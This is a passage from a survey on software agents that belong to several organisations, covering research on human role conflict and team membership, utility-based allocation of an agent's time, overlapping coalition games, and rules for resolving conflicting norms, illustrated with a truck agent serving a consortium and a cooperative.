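Role conflict is unpleasant but seems to do little harm to people's work. Jackson and Schuler pooled studies of role conflict in *A Meta-analysis and Conceptual Critique of Research on Role Ambiguity* (1985). After correction for measurement error, its correlation was about 0.4 with tension and about −0.5 with job satisfaction. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) In *Jackson and Schuler (1985) revisited*, Tubre and Collins (2000) found a correlation of only −0.07 with job performance.

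*A Meta-Analysis of Work Demand Stressors and Job Performance* (Gilboa, Shirom and colleagues, 2008) reports a correlation of −0.10 between role conflict and job performance, based on 112 samples with 23,400 employees. Differences in role conflict therefore account for about 1 per cent of the differences in performance. The correlation varied between settings, with a likely range of −0.28 to 0.08, which includes zero.

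Role ambiguity, or uncertainty about what a job requires, did more damage, with a correlation of −0.24. Gilboa and colleagues suggest this is because people who know that two demands conflict can negotiate priorities and delivery dates with those who made them, while people who do not know what others want have little to negotiate about. If they are right, an organisation does its members less harm by stating an awkward demand clearly than by leaving them guessing.

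Self-reported performance is a smaller problem for these results than it might seem. The correlation between role conflict and performance was −0.09 when employees rated their own work, −0.12 when supervisors rated it, and −0.08 for objective measures such as sales. Role conflict itself, however, is measured almost entirely by self-report. Gilboa and colleagues included only studies that measured stress as employees perceived it. About 85 per cent of the studies in Jackson and Schuler's review used the same questionnaire scales, and critics doubt that these separate conflict from ambiguity. One analysis found that people's answers depended more on whether a question described something stressful or comfortable than on which of the two it was meant to measure.

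The results for tension and satisfaction are more doubtful, because the same employees usually reported both the conflict and the strain. Someone unhappy at work for other reasons may well report more of both. The correlations also cannot show whether the conflict came first, since poor work may attract conflicting instructions.

### Working in several teams

Belonging to several teams is closer to the truck agent's position, although the teams usually belong to one employer. O'Leary, Mortensen and Woolley (2011) cited estimates that between 65 and 95 per cent of knowledge workers were in more than one project team at a time. Their paper, *Multiple Team Membership*, proposes a model in which the number of teams and the variety among them have different effects on productivity and learning.

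According to the model, joining a second or third team at first makes people more productive, because they fill idle hours and adopt better working habits. With more teams, the time they lose in switching and coordinating schedules outweighs these gains, and productivity falls. People also learn less as the number of teams grows, because they have less time to absorb what they see. Teams with different tasks, tools and people offer more to learn, up to a point, but switching between them takes longer. A firm that wants both productivity and learning therefore has to balance the two, perhaps by assigning each person to a few moderately different teams.

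Field studies support parts of this. Bertolotti and colleagues (2015) found that the performance of research and development teams rose and then fell as their members joined more teams, as predicted. Cummings and Haas (2012) studied 285 teams in a multinational company, using performance ratings from executives. Teams did better when members gave them a larger share of their time. They also did better when members belonged to more other teams, which surprised the researchers. Such members may bring useful knowledge with them, or managers may put their best people in the most teams.

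Van de Brake and colleagues (2018) used five years of records on 1,875 employees of one organisation to examine the order of events. People who joined more teams performed worse at first and better later. High performers also went on to join more teams, so a comparison at a single moment would confuse cause and effect. The long-run benefit is little help to someone with too much to do on one day, but it is a reason against leaving an organisation after the first difficult month.

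### Loyalty to an employer and a union

An employer and a trade union are independent organisations that often want opposite things from the same person. After the Second World War, American researchers asked whether workers had to choose between the two. Theodore Purcell interviewed meatpackers and found that most were loyal to both the company and the union, a state he called dual allegiance. A 1994 meta-analysis by Reed, Young and McHugh found a positive average correlation between commitment to the employer and commitment to the union.

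Angle and Perry (1986) studied workers at municipal bus companies and found that commitment to both management and union was more common where the two cooperated. So organisations can reduce the strain on their shared members by cooperating, even if neither changes what it asks of them.

A positive correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it would also appear if some workers cared about both organisations and the rest about neither. Commitment is also an attitude, which a questionnaire can measure when there is no dispute, whereas during a strike even a worker committed to both has to go in or stay out. These studies show that people can be sincere members of two opposed organisations, but they provide little evidence about which one people will follow when they have to choose, or about what the law requires of them.

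### What could apply to artificial agents

Legitimacy carries over to agents most easily, because it depends on rules they can look up. The patrol-car example suggests checking separately whether the sender has the authority to make this kind of request and whether this particular request is reasonable. The consortium's dispatcher may have the authority to call out the truck on Friday but not to decide what happens to the cooperative's milk. An agent that merged the two checks would either obey every request from an authorised sender or refuse reasonable requests along with bad ones.

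The superintendents took sanctions into account, and an agent can look up written ones too, but their behaviour is a poor guide to what an agent should do. An agent that copied them would deliver groceries while a town went without water because the cooperative had the larger fine. As with the fee for Friday's work, a member can give its own fines some weight, but a delegate should count only what its principals would lose.

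Machines also need time and resources to switch between organisations, though the amounts will differ from those for people. The truck has to return to the depot and exchange its refrigeration unit for a water tank, and a software agent has to load another organisation's records and rules. Designers can measure these demands directly, but part of the burden on people is psychological. Sophie Leroy (2009) found that people who leave a task unfinished keep thinking about it and do worse at the next one. The number of teams at which a person's productivity starts to fall is therefore a poor guide to how many organisations a software agent can serve.

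The findings on tension, satisfaction and loyalty depend on human psychology, so there is no reason to expect them in an agent that does not get anxious. Even the small effect on performance may not carry over, because Gilboa and colleagues attribute it partly to the effort people spend coping with stress. An artificial agent would still lose the time it spent negotiating with both organisations. A person who feels torn may also complain before anything goes wrong, whereas an agent will report a conflict only if its designer has given it a way to detect one.

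## How can an agent value and divide its work among organisations?

A software agent can choose between competing commitments only if its designer has given it some way to compare them, whereas a school superintendent can choose between a board meeting and an evening at home without putting a number on either. The agents discussed here are members of their organisations, so they can use their own valuations. A delegate would also need weights that are fair from its principals' standpoint.

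### Motivational quantities

Wagner and Lesser (1999), in *Relating Quantified Motivations for Organizationally Situated Agents*, proposed a method for agents that serve different organisations for different reasons. Their example is an agent that gathers financial news for the brokerage firm Merrill Lynch and builds investment profiles of companies. It belongs to the firm, to a group of news-gathering specialists that includes an agent at the rival firm Schwab, and to a wider organisation of financial information agents that includes one working for an independent broker. It helps colleagues at Merrill Lynch because that is its job, and it helps the independent broker for money. It can trade either money or professional favours with the Schwab agent. Requests arrive at any time, and the agent cannot fulfil them all.

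In this method, each relationship has its own medium of exchange, which Wagner and Lesser call a motivational quantity. Money is one such quantity, and goodwill with a particular colleague is another. Two agents can deal with each other only if they have a quantity in common or can create one.

Every task produces some quantities and may consume others. Answering a colleague's request produces goodwill inside the firm but uses part of the month's internet connection time. Answering the independent broker produces money and uses a different resource. The agent also has a chore of its own, updating its list of news sources, which it can do itself or pay the Schwab agent to do. Some tasks have more than one possible reward, for example when a client can pay in cash, call in a favour, or do some of both.

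The agent then needs to know what these quantities are worth to it. A utility curve turns the amount of each quantity into utility, a number that represents how much the agent prefers an outcome. In the simplest version of the method, the agent converts these utilities to a common scale and adds them up. If *q*₁ is the agent's stock of the first quantity, *u*₁ the utility curve for it and *ω*₁ the conversion to the common scale, the total is

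*U* = *ω*₁(*u*₁(*q*₁)) + *ω*₂(*u*₂(*q*₂)) + …

For each task, the agent works out how its stocks would change and how much that would raise or lower *U*, then chooses the task with the largest gain. Suppose the independent broker's fee would add 8 to the agent's utility, but the work would use resources worth 3. The net gain is 5, so if updating its own sources would add 6, the agent should do that first.

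Because utility depends on the stocks the agent already has, its recent work can change which client it prefers to help next. Suppose the agent has two clients at Merrill Lynch, a fund manager and a retail broker. It values *m* units of the fund manager's goodwill at 2√*m* and *n* units of the broker's at √*n*, and each job earns one unit. If it has one unit of each, another job for the fund manager adds 2(√2 − 1), or about 0.83, while another job for the broker adds only 0.41, so it should help the fund manager first. But once it has six units of the fund manager's goodwill, a seventh adds only 0.39. A job for the broker still adds 0.41, so the agent should help the broker next. Wagner and Lesser describe a similar case, in which the firm generally ranks one client above another but the agent may reasonably turn to the lower-ranked client after working for the higher-ranked one for a long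 time.

The shift happens here because both curves flatten out. With straight lines, earlier work would make no difference, and the agent would go on serving the fund manager for as long as he had requests. Wagner and Lesser leave the shape of the curves to the designer, who can give an important organisation a steeper one.

Wagner and Lesser also acknowledge that choosing the task with the largest immediate gain works only if the tasks have no deadlines and the quantities will be worth as much later as they are now. This method also makes paying another agent for help look worse than working alone. The Schwab agent would produce the same updated list of sources, so any price counts against using it, while the time saved is ignored. They were extending their scheduler to include that time.

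A larger difficulty is that someone has to supply all the curves, along with detailed information about tasks and organisational goals. Wagner and Lesser thought agents could learn some of this, but they still translated organisations' goals into curves by hand, and the method had not yet been used much. They also assumed that one agent cannot normally compute another's utility, because that utility depends on what the other agent is doing at the time. An organisation may therefore be unable to predict whether a member will accept its next request, even if it knows which other organisations the member belongs to.

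### Dividing the truck's ten hours

The same idea can help the truck agent divide its Friday. Let *x* be the number of hours it gives to the consortium, which leaves 10 − *x* for the cooperative. Suppose the total value to the agent is

*a*√*x* + *b*√(10 − *x*),

where *a* and *b* are the weights it gives to the two organisations. The square roots make each extra hour worth less than the one before, as they would if the agent always delivered the most urgent loads first.

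The agent should move time to the consortium as long as the consortium's next bit of time is worth more than the cooperative's last. At the best division the two are equal, so *a*/(2√*x*) = *b*/(2√(10 − *x*)), which gives

*x* = 10*a*² / (*a*² + *b*²).

If the weights are equal, each organisation gets five hours. If the agent doubles *a*, the consortium gets eight hours and the cooperative two. The ratio of the hours is the square of the ratio of the weights, which a designer could easily overlook. For the consortium to get twice as many hours as the cooperative, *a* should be about 1.4 times *b*.

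A strict ranking can divide Friday's hours in the same way. If the consortium ranks first, it gets the eight hours it asked for, and the cooperative gets the remaining two. But if the consortium had asked for all ten, it would have got them under the ranking, while the weights would still have kept two for the food round. With these curves, an agent using the weights never abandons either organisation, because the first few minutes of work for each are worth so much. An agent using a ranking would cancel the whole food round for a final hour that did the town hardly any good. But a ranking needs no numbers, and the organisations can more easily check whether the agent has followed it.

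Past work can also affect this calculation. Suppose the curves cover the whole week and the agent drove six hours for the consortium on Tuesday. With equal weights, it should give the consortium two hours on Friday and the cooperative eight, so that each gets eight for the week. This split makes sense if the agent wants to stay on good terms with both organisations, but not if it cares about the flooded town, which needs just as much water on Friday whatever the truck did on Tuesday. A designer therefore has to decide whether each curve represents the agent's relationship with an organisation or the need for the work.

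The formula also assumes that any number of hours is useful. The trip with the water tank takes eight hours, and a truck that turns back after five has delivered nothing, so the agent has to compare whole plans. It can take the tank and deliver no food, or take bottled water to the railway yard in three hours and spend six visiting every shop. It can also take the bottled water and leave all the food at a central shop.

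### Goods without a common scale

The truck agent can reject the last of these plans without weights, because it delivers the same water as the second and serves the shops less well. To choose between the other two, it has to decide how much food the extra water is worth. Wagner and Lesser kept their quantities separate because of such comparisons, calling the quantities "not interchangeable". For example, a favour will not buy anything at the local store, and work on your yard is worth nothing to a colleague who is not also your neighbour. Wagner and Lesser used a common scale only to keep the presentation simple. Their method requires only that the agent can tell which of two situations it prefers.

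A common scale is a bad idea for some goods, even if the agent could construct one. The truck agent knows from the cooperative's confidential orders that a shop will close. If it valued keeping this secret at 40 points, it would reveal the secret as soon as the consortium's need for shelters was worth 41, and the cooperative would have been wrong to trust the agent. The agent can instead treat confidentiality as a limit. It first discards every plan that would reveal the secret, then weighs the hours in the plans that remain. Limits work less well for things that come in degrees, such as punctuality, because a limit treats a one-minute delay the same as a one-day delay.

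### One role at a time

An agent can also keep its work for each organisation separate by working for them in turn. *Enacting and Deacting Roles in Agent Programming* (Dastani and colleagues, 2004) describes agent programs that do this. An agent enacts a role when it takes on the role's goals and rules, and deacts it when it gives them up. In between, it can activate and deactivate the role. It may have several roles at once, but only one is active at a time, and the agent acts on that role's goals. The truck agent could be an active haulier until noon, deactivate the role with two shops still to visit, and activate its role as emergency carrier. It could return to the two shops later because it would not have deacted the haulier role.

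This arrangement stops the agent from applying one organisation's rules to the other's work. It does not determine when the agent should switch roles, so the designer needs a separate rule for that, perhaps based on utilities. An agent that considers only its role as an emergency carrier may also promise the dispatcher an hour that it has already promised to a shop, so it should check new promises against all its roles, including the inactive ones.

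Switching also takes time, which can make it better not to divide the day. Suppose the truck loses *c* hours in changing from food to water. The best division of the remaining time is worth √((*a*² + *b*²)(10 − *c*)), and a whole day for the consortium is worth *a*√10. Dividing the day is therefore better only if the change takes less than five hours when the weights are equal, or less than two hours when *a* is twice *b*.

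### Groups that share members

When an agent moves its time from one organisation to another, the other members may respond. The calculations above do not include these responses, but the agent has to take them into account. Researchers study them with models of coalitions, which are groups of agents that pool resources for a task and share the earnings.

Most early models allowed each agent to join only one coalition. Shehory and Kraus published methods for forming coalitions with shared members in 1996 and 1998. In the 1996 version, agents have various capabilities and contribute some of them to each coalition they join. Shehory and Kraus did not examine whether the members would want to stay. In *Cooperative Games with Overlapping Coalitions* (2014), Chalkiadakis, Elkind and colleagues addressed this question with a model they had introduced in 2010.

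In their model, each agent has one unit of a resource, such as a day's work, and can split it in any way. A coalition is a list of contributions (*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ), where *r*₁ is the fraction of its resource that agent 1 puts in, and a function *v* gives the coalition's earnings. An agent's contributions to all its coalitions can total at most one. The contributors may divide a coalition's earnings however they like, but nobody else can receive a share.

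Coalitions that share members can earn more in total. Suppose three agents have two hours each, and a job takes three hours and pays 1. If each agent can join only one coalition, they can finish one job. If one agent gives an hour to each of the other two, they can finish two jobs.

### How others treat a deserter

An agreement is stable if no group of agents can all earn more by deserting some or all of their coalitions. The core is the set of stable agreements. When agents belong to only one coalition, a deserter gives up its share of that coalition's earnings. An agent with two memberships can desert one and keep the other, so its decision depends on how the remaining partners react.

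An example from Chalkiadakis and colleagues, recast here with building crews, shows how much this matters. A small firm has four crews and a large firm has six. A five-crew project earns 15 and a four-crew project earns 10. The firms run two five-crew projects together. The large firm puts four crews into the first project and receives 8, and puts two into the second and receives 7. Each firm therefore earns 15 in total.

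The large firm could pull its four crews out of the first project and earn 10 with them on its own. If the small firm then excludes it from the second project too, the large firm ends up with 10 and would have done better to stay. If the small firm keeps it in the second project, the large firm earns 10 + 7 = 17 and has good reason to leave the first project.

Chalkiadakis and colleagues define three versions of the core, which differ in what deserters can expect:

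- In the conservative core, deserters receive nothing more from any coalition they share with agents who stay.
- In the refined core, they keep their share from coalitions in which they leave their contribution unchanged, and lose it wherever they change it.
- In the optimistic core, they can also reduce a contribution and keep whatever that coalition still earns after the others have received their original shares.

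The table shows three ways for the firms to run their two projects. Each firm earns 15 in all of them.

| Large firm's crews in each project | Large firm's pay from each | Conservative | Refined | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 8 and 7 | Stable | Unstable | Unstable |
| 3 and 3 | 12 and 3 | Stable | Stable | Unstable |
| 3 and 3 | 8 and 7 | Stable | Stable | Stable |

Once the crews are evenly divided, the large firm cannot take enough of them out of a single project to run one of its own. But in the second row, it can take one crew out of the first project, which then has four crews and earns 10. The small firm was getting only 3 from that project, so the large firm keeps 7. It also abandons the second project and uses its four free crews to earn another 10, for a total of 17. Paying the small firm more for the first project removes this incentive.

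When partners respond more leniently to desertion, deserting becomes more attractive and fewer agreements hold. Every agreement in the optimistic core is also in the refined core, and every agreement in the refined core is also in the conservative core. Some games have agreements that hold under the harshest response but none that hold under a milder one.

The harsh response is plausible when partners conclude from a desertion that the agent cannot be trusted anywhere. The refined response is plausible when the desertion does not affect them and they see no reason to punish it, or when they never hear about it. If the consortium and the cooperative are separate groups in the AGR model, neither can see inside the other. The truck agent could then neglect the consortium without losing its place in the cooperative, unless the cooperative found out.

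An older theory, Aubin's fuzzy games of 1981, is even more lenient. It assumes that agents who withdraw 40 per cent of their resources keep 60 per cent of their earnings. Chalkiadakis and colleagues point out that this is unrealistic for a task that needs everyone's full effort, because any withdrawal makes the task fail and leaves nothing to share.

### Arbitration functions

Zick and Elkind, in *Arbitrators in Overlapping Coalition Formation Games* (2011), brought these responses into a single framework. An arbitration function takes the current agreement, the group that deserts and the resources it withdraws, and gives the amount that each shared coalition then pays the deserters. An agreement is stable if every possible group *S* satisfies

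*p*(*S*) ≥ *A**(*S*).

Here *p*(*S*) is what the group earns now. *A**(*S*) is the most it could earn by deserting, counting its new projects and the payments set by the arbitration function. Any penalties for breaking commitments would have to be subtracted from *A**(*S*).

The framework can also describe responses between the harsh and the mild. *Cooperative Games with Overlapping Coalitions: Charting the Tractability Frontier* (Zick, Chalkiadakis and colleagues, 2014) discusses a "sensitive" response, in which everyone directly affected by a desertion refuses to work with the deserter elsewhere. Suppose the truck agent has one project with a charity, one with a shop, and one with both, and it deserts the first. Under the conservative response, it gets nothing from the other two. Under the sensitive response, it is still paid for the project with the shop, but not for the joint project,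 because the charity is part of it. Under the refined response, it is paid for both. An agent whose organisations have members in common should therefore be more careful about deserting one of them.

All these models assume that agents will desert if it pays them to do so, which makes them models of members rather than delegates.

### Spare time can help or harm

Allowing agents to join several coalitions can make an unstable situation stable. Suppose the three agents have two hours each and a job needs three hours and pays 1. If they can complete only one job, at least one agent receives part of the payment, and the other two can drop that agent and share the full amount. If they can complete two jobs, each agent can receive 2/3. Any two agents then receive 4/3 together, more than the 1 they could earn on their own, and the agreement is stable even under the optimistic response.

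But letting agents split their time can also make agreements unstable. Suppose one agent has nine hours and two others have one hour each. An eight-hour job pays 100, and a two-hour job pays 1. If each agent can join only one coalition, the first agent does the big job, the other two share the small one, and nobody has a reason to change. If agents can split their time, the first agent has an hour left over that it can sell to either of the others. The small job needs only two of the three available hours, so whatever the agents agree, someone can offer one of the others a better deal. No agreement is stable, even if deserters lose everything from their old partners. The truck agent could cause similar instability by offering a spare hour to different partners.

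### What agents can compute

One agent with ten hours and two organisations can try every division into whole hours, but larger networks are harder. Chalkiadakis and colleagues studied games like the one with the building crews, in which a task pays a fixed amount once it has enough resources. When the quantities can be very large, no known method can quickly check in every case whether an agreement is stable, even with a single agent. When the quantities are small, an agent can quickly check whether an agreement is in the conservative core, but there is no known fast method for the refined and optimistic cores. Under the conservative response, deserters only have to find the best use of their own resources. Under the other two, they also have to choose which shared projects to keep, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

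Zick and colleagues found that the most profitable set of coalitions can be hard to compute, even if agents work only in pairs and none has more than three units of resource. It becomes manageable to compute if the possible partnerships also form a tree, with no closed loops. Agents can then also check stability quickly if each coalition responds only to what the deserters did to it. The conservative, refined and optimistic responses meet this condition, but the sensitive response does not, because it allows a coalition to punish an agent for what it did to another coalition.

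They also identified a class of games that always have a stable agreement, even under the optimistic response. In these games, a task's earnings are proportional to the smallest contribution any participant makes. Suppose the truck can work with a consortium crew that has eight hours and a cooperative crew that has six. An hour of joint work earns 3 with the consortium's crew and 2 with the cooperative's. If the truck has ten hours, the best plan is to spend eight with the consortium's crew and two with the cooperative's, which earns 28.

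To divide this money, Zick and colleagues give each participant an hourly rate equal to what one more hour of its time would add to the total. An extra truck hour would go to the cooperative and add 2. An extra hour from the consortium's crew would move one truck hour from a job that earns 2 to one that earns 3, adding 1. The cooperative's crew already has four idle hours, so another would add nothing. The truck therefore receives 20, the consortium's crew 8, and the cooperative's crew nothing for its two hours of work. This division is stable because no group can do better by deserting, but the cooperative's crew could reasonably complain, so an agent that wants to treat its organisations fairly needs to consider more than stability.

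*Overlapping Coalition Formation Games for Emerging Communication Networks* (2015) applies these ideas to communication networks and adopts the optimistic core because it is easier to compute there. This choice is cautious in one respect, since an agreement that holds when partners are lenient will also hold when they are harsh. But a designer who requires it may reject agreements that would have held in practice, or find that none qualifies.

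Agents may also be able to learn which memberships suit them. *Offline Learning of Nash Stable Coalition Structures with Possibly Overlapping Coalitions* (2026) studies how to find stable sets of memberships from data collected beforehand. Its test for stability is weaker than the core. A set of memberships is Nash stable if no single agent can gain by changing its own memberships while the others keep theirs. In one of its examples, two agents share a group and a third stays alone because it would lose 1 for each of the other two if it joined them. Because the test considers one agent at a time, a set of memberships can pass even if two agents would both gain by leaving together.

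## Which obligation should the agent follow when two cannot both be met?

The truck agent can divide ten hours between two organisations, but if the consortium orders night driving and the cooperative forbids it, the agent has to follow one norm and break the other. Lawyers have old rules for choosing between conflicting laws, and computer scientists have adapted them for software agents.

### Three priority rules

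The best-known rules for choosing between conflicting norms are *lex superior*, which favours the norm from the higher authority, *lex posterior*, which favours the later norm, and *lex specialis*, which favours the more specific one. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* illustrates *lex specialis* with John Horty's example of table manners. Diners should not eat with their fingers unless the dish is asparagus, in which case they should. A diner served asparagus can follow the more specific norm without knowing who issued either norm or when. Most of the resolution methods that Santos and colleagues surveyed rank norms in some way, and several use these three rules.

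The rules can disagree even inside one organisation. Suppose the cooperative has three norms about the road into town:

| Issued by | Issued in | Applies to | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | January | All trucks | Motorway |
| Depot manager | March | Trucks with chilled food on Fridays | Valley road |
| Dispatcher | June | Trucks with chilled food | Coast road |

On a Friday with milk on board, all three norms apply to the truck agent. It would take the motorway under *lex superior*, the valley road under *lex specialis*, and the coast road under *lex posterior*. The cooperative therefore has to rank these priority rules as well, and its board has the authority to do so.

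### Why the rules fail between independent organisations

*Lex superior* works only if one hierarchy includes both authorities. *Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems* (Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman, 2008) attaches to each norm the role of the authority behind it, and favours the norm whose role ranks higher. In its military example, commanders rank above lieutenants, lieutenants above sergeants, and sergeants above soldiers. No such ranking connects the consortium's dispatcher with the cooperative's booking clerk, so the rule can't settle a conflict between them. It could if a higher authority had power over both, such as a government that could requisition trucks in a flood.

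*Lex posterior* would favour the consortium, because it called on Thursday evening, after the cooperative had made its booking. But this is a poor reason, since the cooperative could regain priority by repeating its booking at midnight, and the consortium could do the same by calling again at one. Inside a single organisation, a new rule usually means that the people in charge have changed their minds, but the consortium's call is no evidence that anyone at the cooperative has done so.

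*Lex specialis* has a similar weakness. An exception makes sense when its author knows the general rule and wants to limit it, but the consortium has no power to make exceptions to the cooperative's rules. It could still win under *lex specialis* just by wording its call more narrowly, for example by addressing it to "refrigerated trucks at the north depot on Fridays".

According to Santos and colleagues, Şensoy and colleagues (2012) restrict both rules for such reasons. They apply *lex posterior* only to norms from the same authority, because dates from different authorities can mislead. They apply *lex specialis* only if both norms belong to the same organisation and one can count as an exception to the other. With these restrictions, neither rule applies to a dispute between the consortium and the cooperative.

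Şensoy and colleagues also propose a way to resolve conflicts without ranking the norms. Many norms expire under certain conditions, and an agent can use planning software to find actions that bring those conditions about. For example, if a flood alarm requires the truck agent to leave its delivery route while the chilled food on board requires it to stay, the agent can unload the food into the nearest shop's refrigerator. The delivery rule then no longer applies, and the agent has broken neither norm. The agent must still respect the rule's purpose, because leaving the food on the pavement would also end the obligation. In the worst case, finding a plan can be very slow.

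### Ranking the agent's roles

If the organisations have no common ranking, the agent can use one of its own. Cholvy and Cuppens (1995) proposed that an agent with several roles should merge them by ranking them. The agent adopts all the norms of the highest role, then those of the next role that do not conflict with them, and so on. Santos and colleagues retell Cholvy and Cuppens's example of a Christian soldier. As a Christian, he ought not to kill his neighbour, but as a soldier, he ought to kill an enemy when ordered to. If he ranks the role of soldier first, he ought to obey the order.

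The ranking comes from outside the method. Cholvy and Cuppens allow it to come from a hierarchy among the roles or, especially in moral dilemmas, from the individual. A soldier who puts his faith first can use the same method and reach the opposite conclusion. The truck agent's roles have no common hierarchy, so if it is a member, it can rank them by its own values. If it is a delegate, ranking the roles means ranking its principals, which it should not do without their agreement.

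Suppose the agent ranks its role as emergency carrier above its role as scheduled haulier. It answers the flood call even if chilled food has to stay in the depot overnight, but it still obeys the cooperative's other rules, such as recording the temperature of the cold room. The agent can also announce its ranking so that the cooperative knows, when it books the truck, that flood calls take priority.

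However, ranking whole roles is crude. If emergency carriers must file a mileage report by noon, the agent would have to let milk spoil rather than file the report late. The designer could avoid this by dividing the role into smaller ones or by letting the ranking change with the situation.

An agent that belongs to three or more organisations might instead use a majority vote. Cholvy and Garion developed a majority logic in 2004 for merging conflicting information. If two databases list John as a student and a third does not, the merged database lists him as a student. This approach is more reasonable for facts than for obligations. Independent sources are less likely to make the same mistake, but a town needs water just as much when two shops agree that milk should come first.

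### Beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires

A member's own desires may also conflict with its obligations. *The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) introduces BOID, an agent design that takes account of both. It adds obligations to the beliefs, desires and intentions of a BDI agent, and has a component for each of the four.

Each component contains rules of the form "if *a*, then *w*". The agent starts with a set containing its observations and adds conclusions to it. It can apply a rule if *a* is already in the set and *w* does not contradict anything there. It applies its belief rules until no more can be applied, then applies one rule from the next component and returns to its belief rules to work out the consequences. Each conclusion blocks any later one that contradicts it, so the order of the components determines which one prevails.

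An agent's beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires can be ranked in 24 orders. Broersen and colleagues keep the six that start with beliefs, because an agent that puts its desires before its beliefs engages in wishful thinking. It might want a long vacation, know that it cannot get time off work, and conclude that it will go anyway. In the remaining orders, an agent is "social" if its obligations override its desires, and "selfish" if its desires override its obligations. It is "stable" if its earlier intentions override both its desires and its obligations.

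In one example, an agent intends to go to a conference and would like a good hotel, but it must not spend too much, and it learns that a secretary has booked an expensive flight. A social agent with the order BIOD applies the obligation before the desire, so it settles for a cheap hotel, which is all it can now afford. A selfish agent with the order BIDO chooses the good hotel. But social agents do not always meet their obligations. If an agent plans to attend a conference and then has to visit its mother-in-law on the same weekend, it goes to the conference under the order BIOD and visits her under BOID.

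These types describe how an agent treats its own wishes, which matters for a member. A delegate has no wishes of its own, so a social delegate and a selfish one are the same. For both kinds of agent, the demands of the consortium and the cooperative are obligations and belong to the same component, so putting obligations before desires doesn't settle which demand to follow.

The simplest version of BOID avoids the problem by giving every rule its own place in the order, so the designer has to rank the obligations individually. A fuller version works out several complete sets of conclusions, and another component selects one. Broersen and colleagues list ways to select it, including at random or by size, but acknowledge that all have drawbacks and leave the choice between them to later research.

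### Narrowing one of the norms

Vasconcelos and colleagues try to preserve as much of both norms as they can. They first use unification, a technique from automated reasoning that looks for values that make two expressions identical. In their method, a prohibition conflicts with an obligation or a permission if three conditions hold:

- unification can match the agents, roles and actions in the two norms,
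- some values satisfy the limits in both norms, and
- the norms are in force at the same time.

In the main example, one norm requires an agent to deploy a sensor at grid positions (*X*, *Y*) with *X* from 10 to 50 and *Y* from 5 to 45. Another norm forbids it to deploy the sensor where *X* is from 5 to 60 and *Y* from 15 to 40. The norms conflict where these two rectangles overlap, with *X* from 10 to 50 and *Y* from 15 to 40.

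The agent then removes the overlap by narrowing one of the norms, which Vasconcelos and colleagues call curtailment. To narrow the prohibition, it reverses each limit of the obligation and adds the result to a separate copy of the prohibition. The obligation has four limits, so the agent gets four copies, with the added conditions *X* < 10, *X* > 50, *Y* < 5 and *Y* > 45. The copies with conditions on *Y* cover nothing, because the prohibition applied only to *Y* from 15 to 40. The other two forbid the strips to the left and right of the obligation's rectangle. The agent could also narrow the obligation in the same way:

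| Norm to narrow | What the obligation still covers | What the prohibition still covers |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | *X* 10 to 50, *Y* 5 to 45 | *X* 5 to just under 10 or just over 50 to 60, *Y* 15 to 40 |
| Obligation | *X* 10 to 50, *Y* 5 to just under 15 or just over 40 to 45 | *X* 5 to 60, *Y* 15 to 40 |

This treats the obligation as covering every position in its rectangle. If a sensor anywhere in the rectangle were enough, the agent could place it at *X* = 20 and *Y* = 10 without breaking either norm.

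The method also works for norms about information. In *Managing Conflict Resolution in Norm-Regulated Environments*, Kollingbaum, Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a system in which nobody may share anything with a certain agent, but everyone must share one particular item with all agents. Either the prohibition can exempt the item, or the obligation can exempt the agent. The truck agent has the same options for its secret about the shop closing. It can exempt soon-to-be-empty buildings from the cooperative's ban on disclosure, or exempt confidential knowledge from the consortium's duty to report.

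Either exception removes the conflict, so the agent needs some other reason to choose between them. *Conflict Resolution in Norm-Regulated Environments via Unification and Constraints* calls this choice "a different matter" and does not discuss it. Vasconcelos and colleagues let the designer write policies for it, including *lex superior* and *lex posterior*. If no policy applies, the agent narrows the norm it has just adopted, which favours the organisation whose norms it adopted first.

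If a designer includes both *lex superior* (the norm from the higher authority prevails) and *lex posterior* (the newer norm prevails), a new norm will prevail even over an old one from a higher authority, which the designer may not expect. This happens because, when a new norm arrives, the program first looks for any policy that would narrow the old one, and *lex posterior* is such a policy. To keep the new norm from prevailing in these cases, the designer has to add conditions to the policies.

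Vasconcelos and colleagues also show how the method could advise people. In their rescue scenario, the commander of team A must evacuate aid workers from a dangerous area, but team A may not fly helicopters in bad weather or share intelligence from its drones. When the weather worsens, the software can suggest an exception that lets team A fly to the workers' location, or one that lets it share intelligence about that location with team B, whose helicopters are not in the bad weather. The commander has to choose, and the norms do not show that team A would still face the bad weather if it were allowed to fly, whereas permission is all it needs to share the intelligence.

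The method also covers only conflicts between a prohibition and another norm, so it would miss Friday's clash between two obligations unless someone rewrote the booking as a ban on using the truck for anything else. If two norms cover exactly the same cases, narrowing one removes it entirely. A new norm that conflicts with ten old ones, each with four limits, could split into as many as 4¹⁰ pieces, or about a million, although Vasconcelos and colleagues consider such cases unlikely.

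The method assumes a single record of norms and the authority to change it, which is the main difficulty for an agent that belongs to independent organisations. *Distributed norm management for multi-agent systems* (Vasconcelos, García-Camino and colleagues, 2011) does without a central record. In its electronic marketplace, an agent can take part in several activities at once, and its actions in one can create duties in another, but all the activities belong to the same marketplace. The truck agent has no authority to change the cooperative's norms, so if it adds an exception in its own memory and reports the shop, the cooperative will still see a breach of confidence.

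### Dropping whole norms

Oren and colleagues (2008) took a different approach, which can also handle conflicts between two obligations. As Santos and colleagues explain, the agent draws a graph with a point for each norm and a line between any two that conflict. It settles some of the conflicts using any preferences it has about the source or kind of norm, such as favouring norms from its boss or obligations over prohibitions. It then drops whole norms until no conflicts remain.

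One way to do this is to pick conflicts at random and drop the lower-priority norm in each. Another is to keep the largest set of norms that contains no conflict. Oren and colleagues also borrowed a method from argumentation theory, which studies how arguments attack and defend one another. They treat norms as arguments and conflicts as attacks, and keep the largest conflict-free set that defends itself, meaning that any outside norm that attacks the set is attacked by a norm in it. If all attacks are mutual, every conflict-free set meets this requirement, because each norm attacks any norm that attacks it. The requirement matters only when the agent's preferences have made some attacks one-sided.

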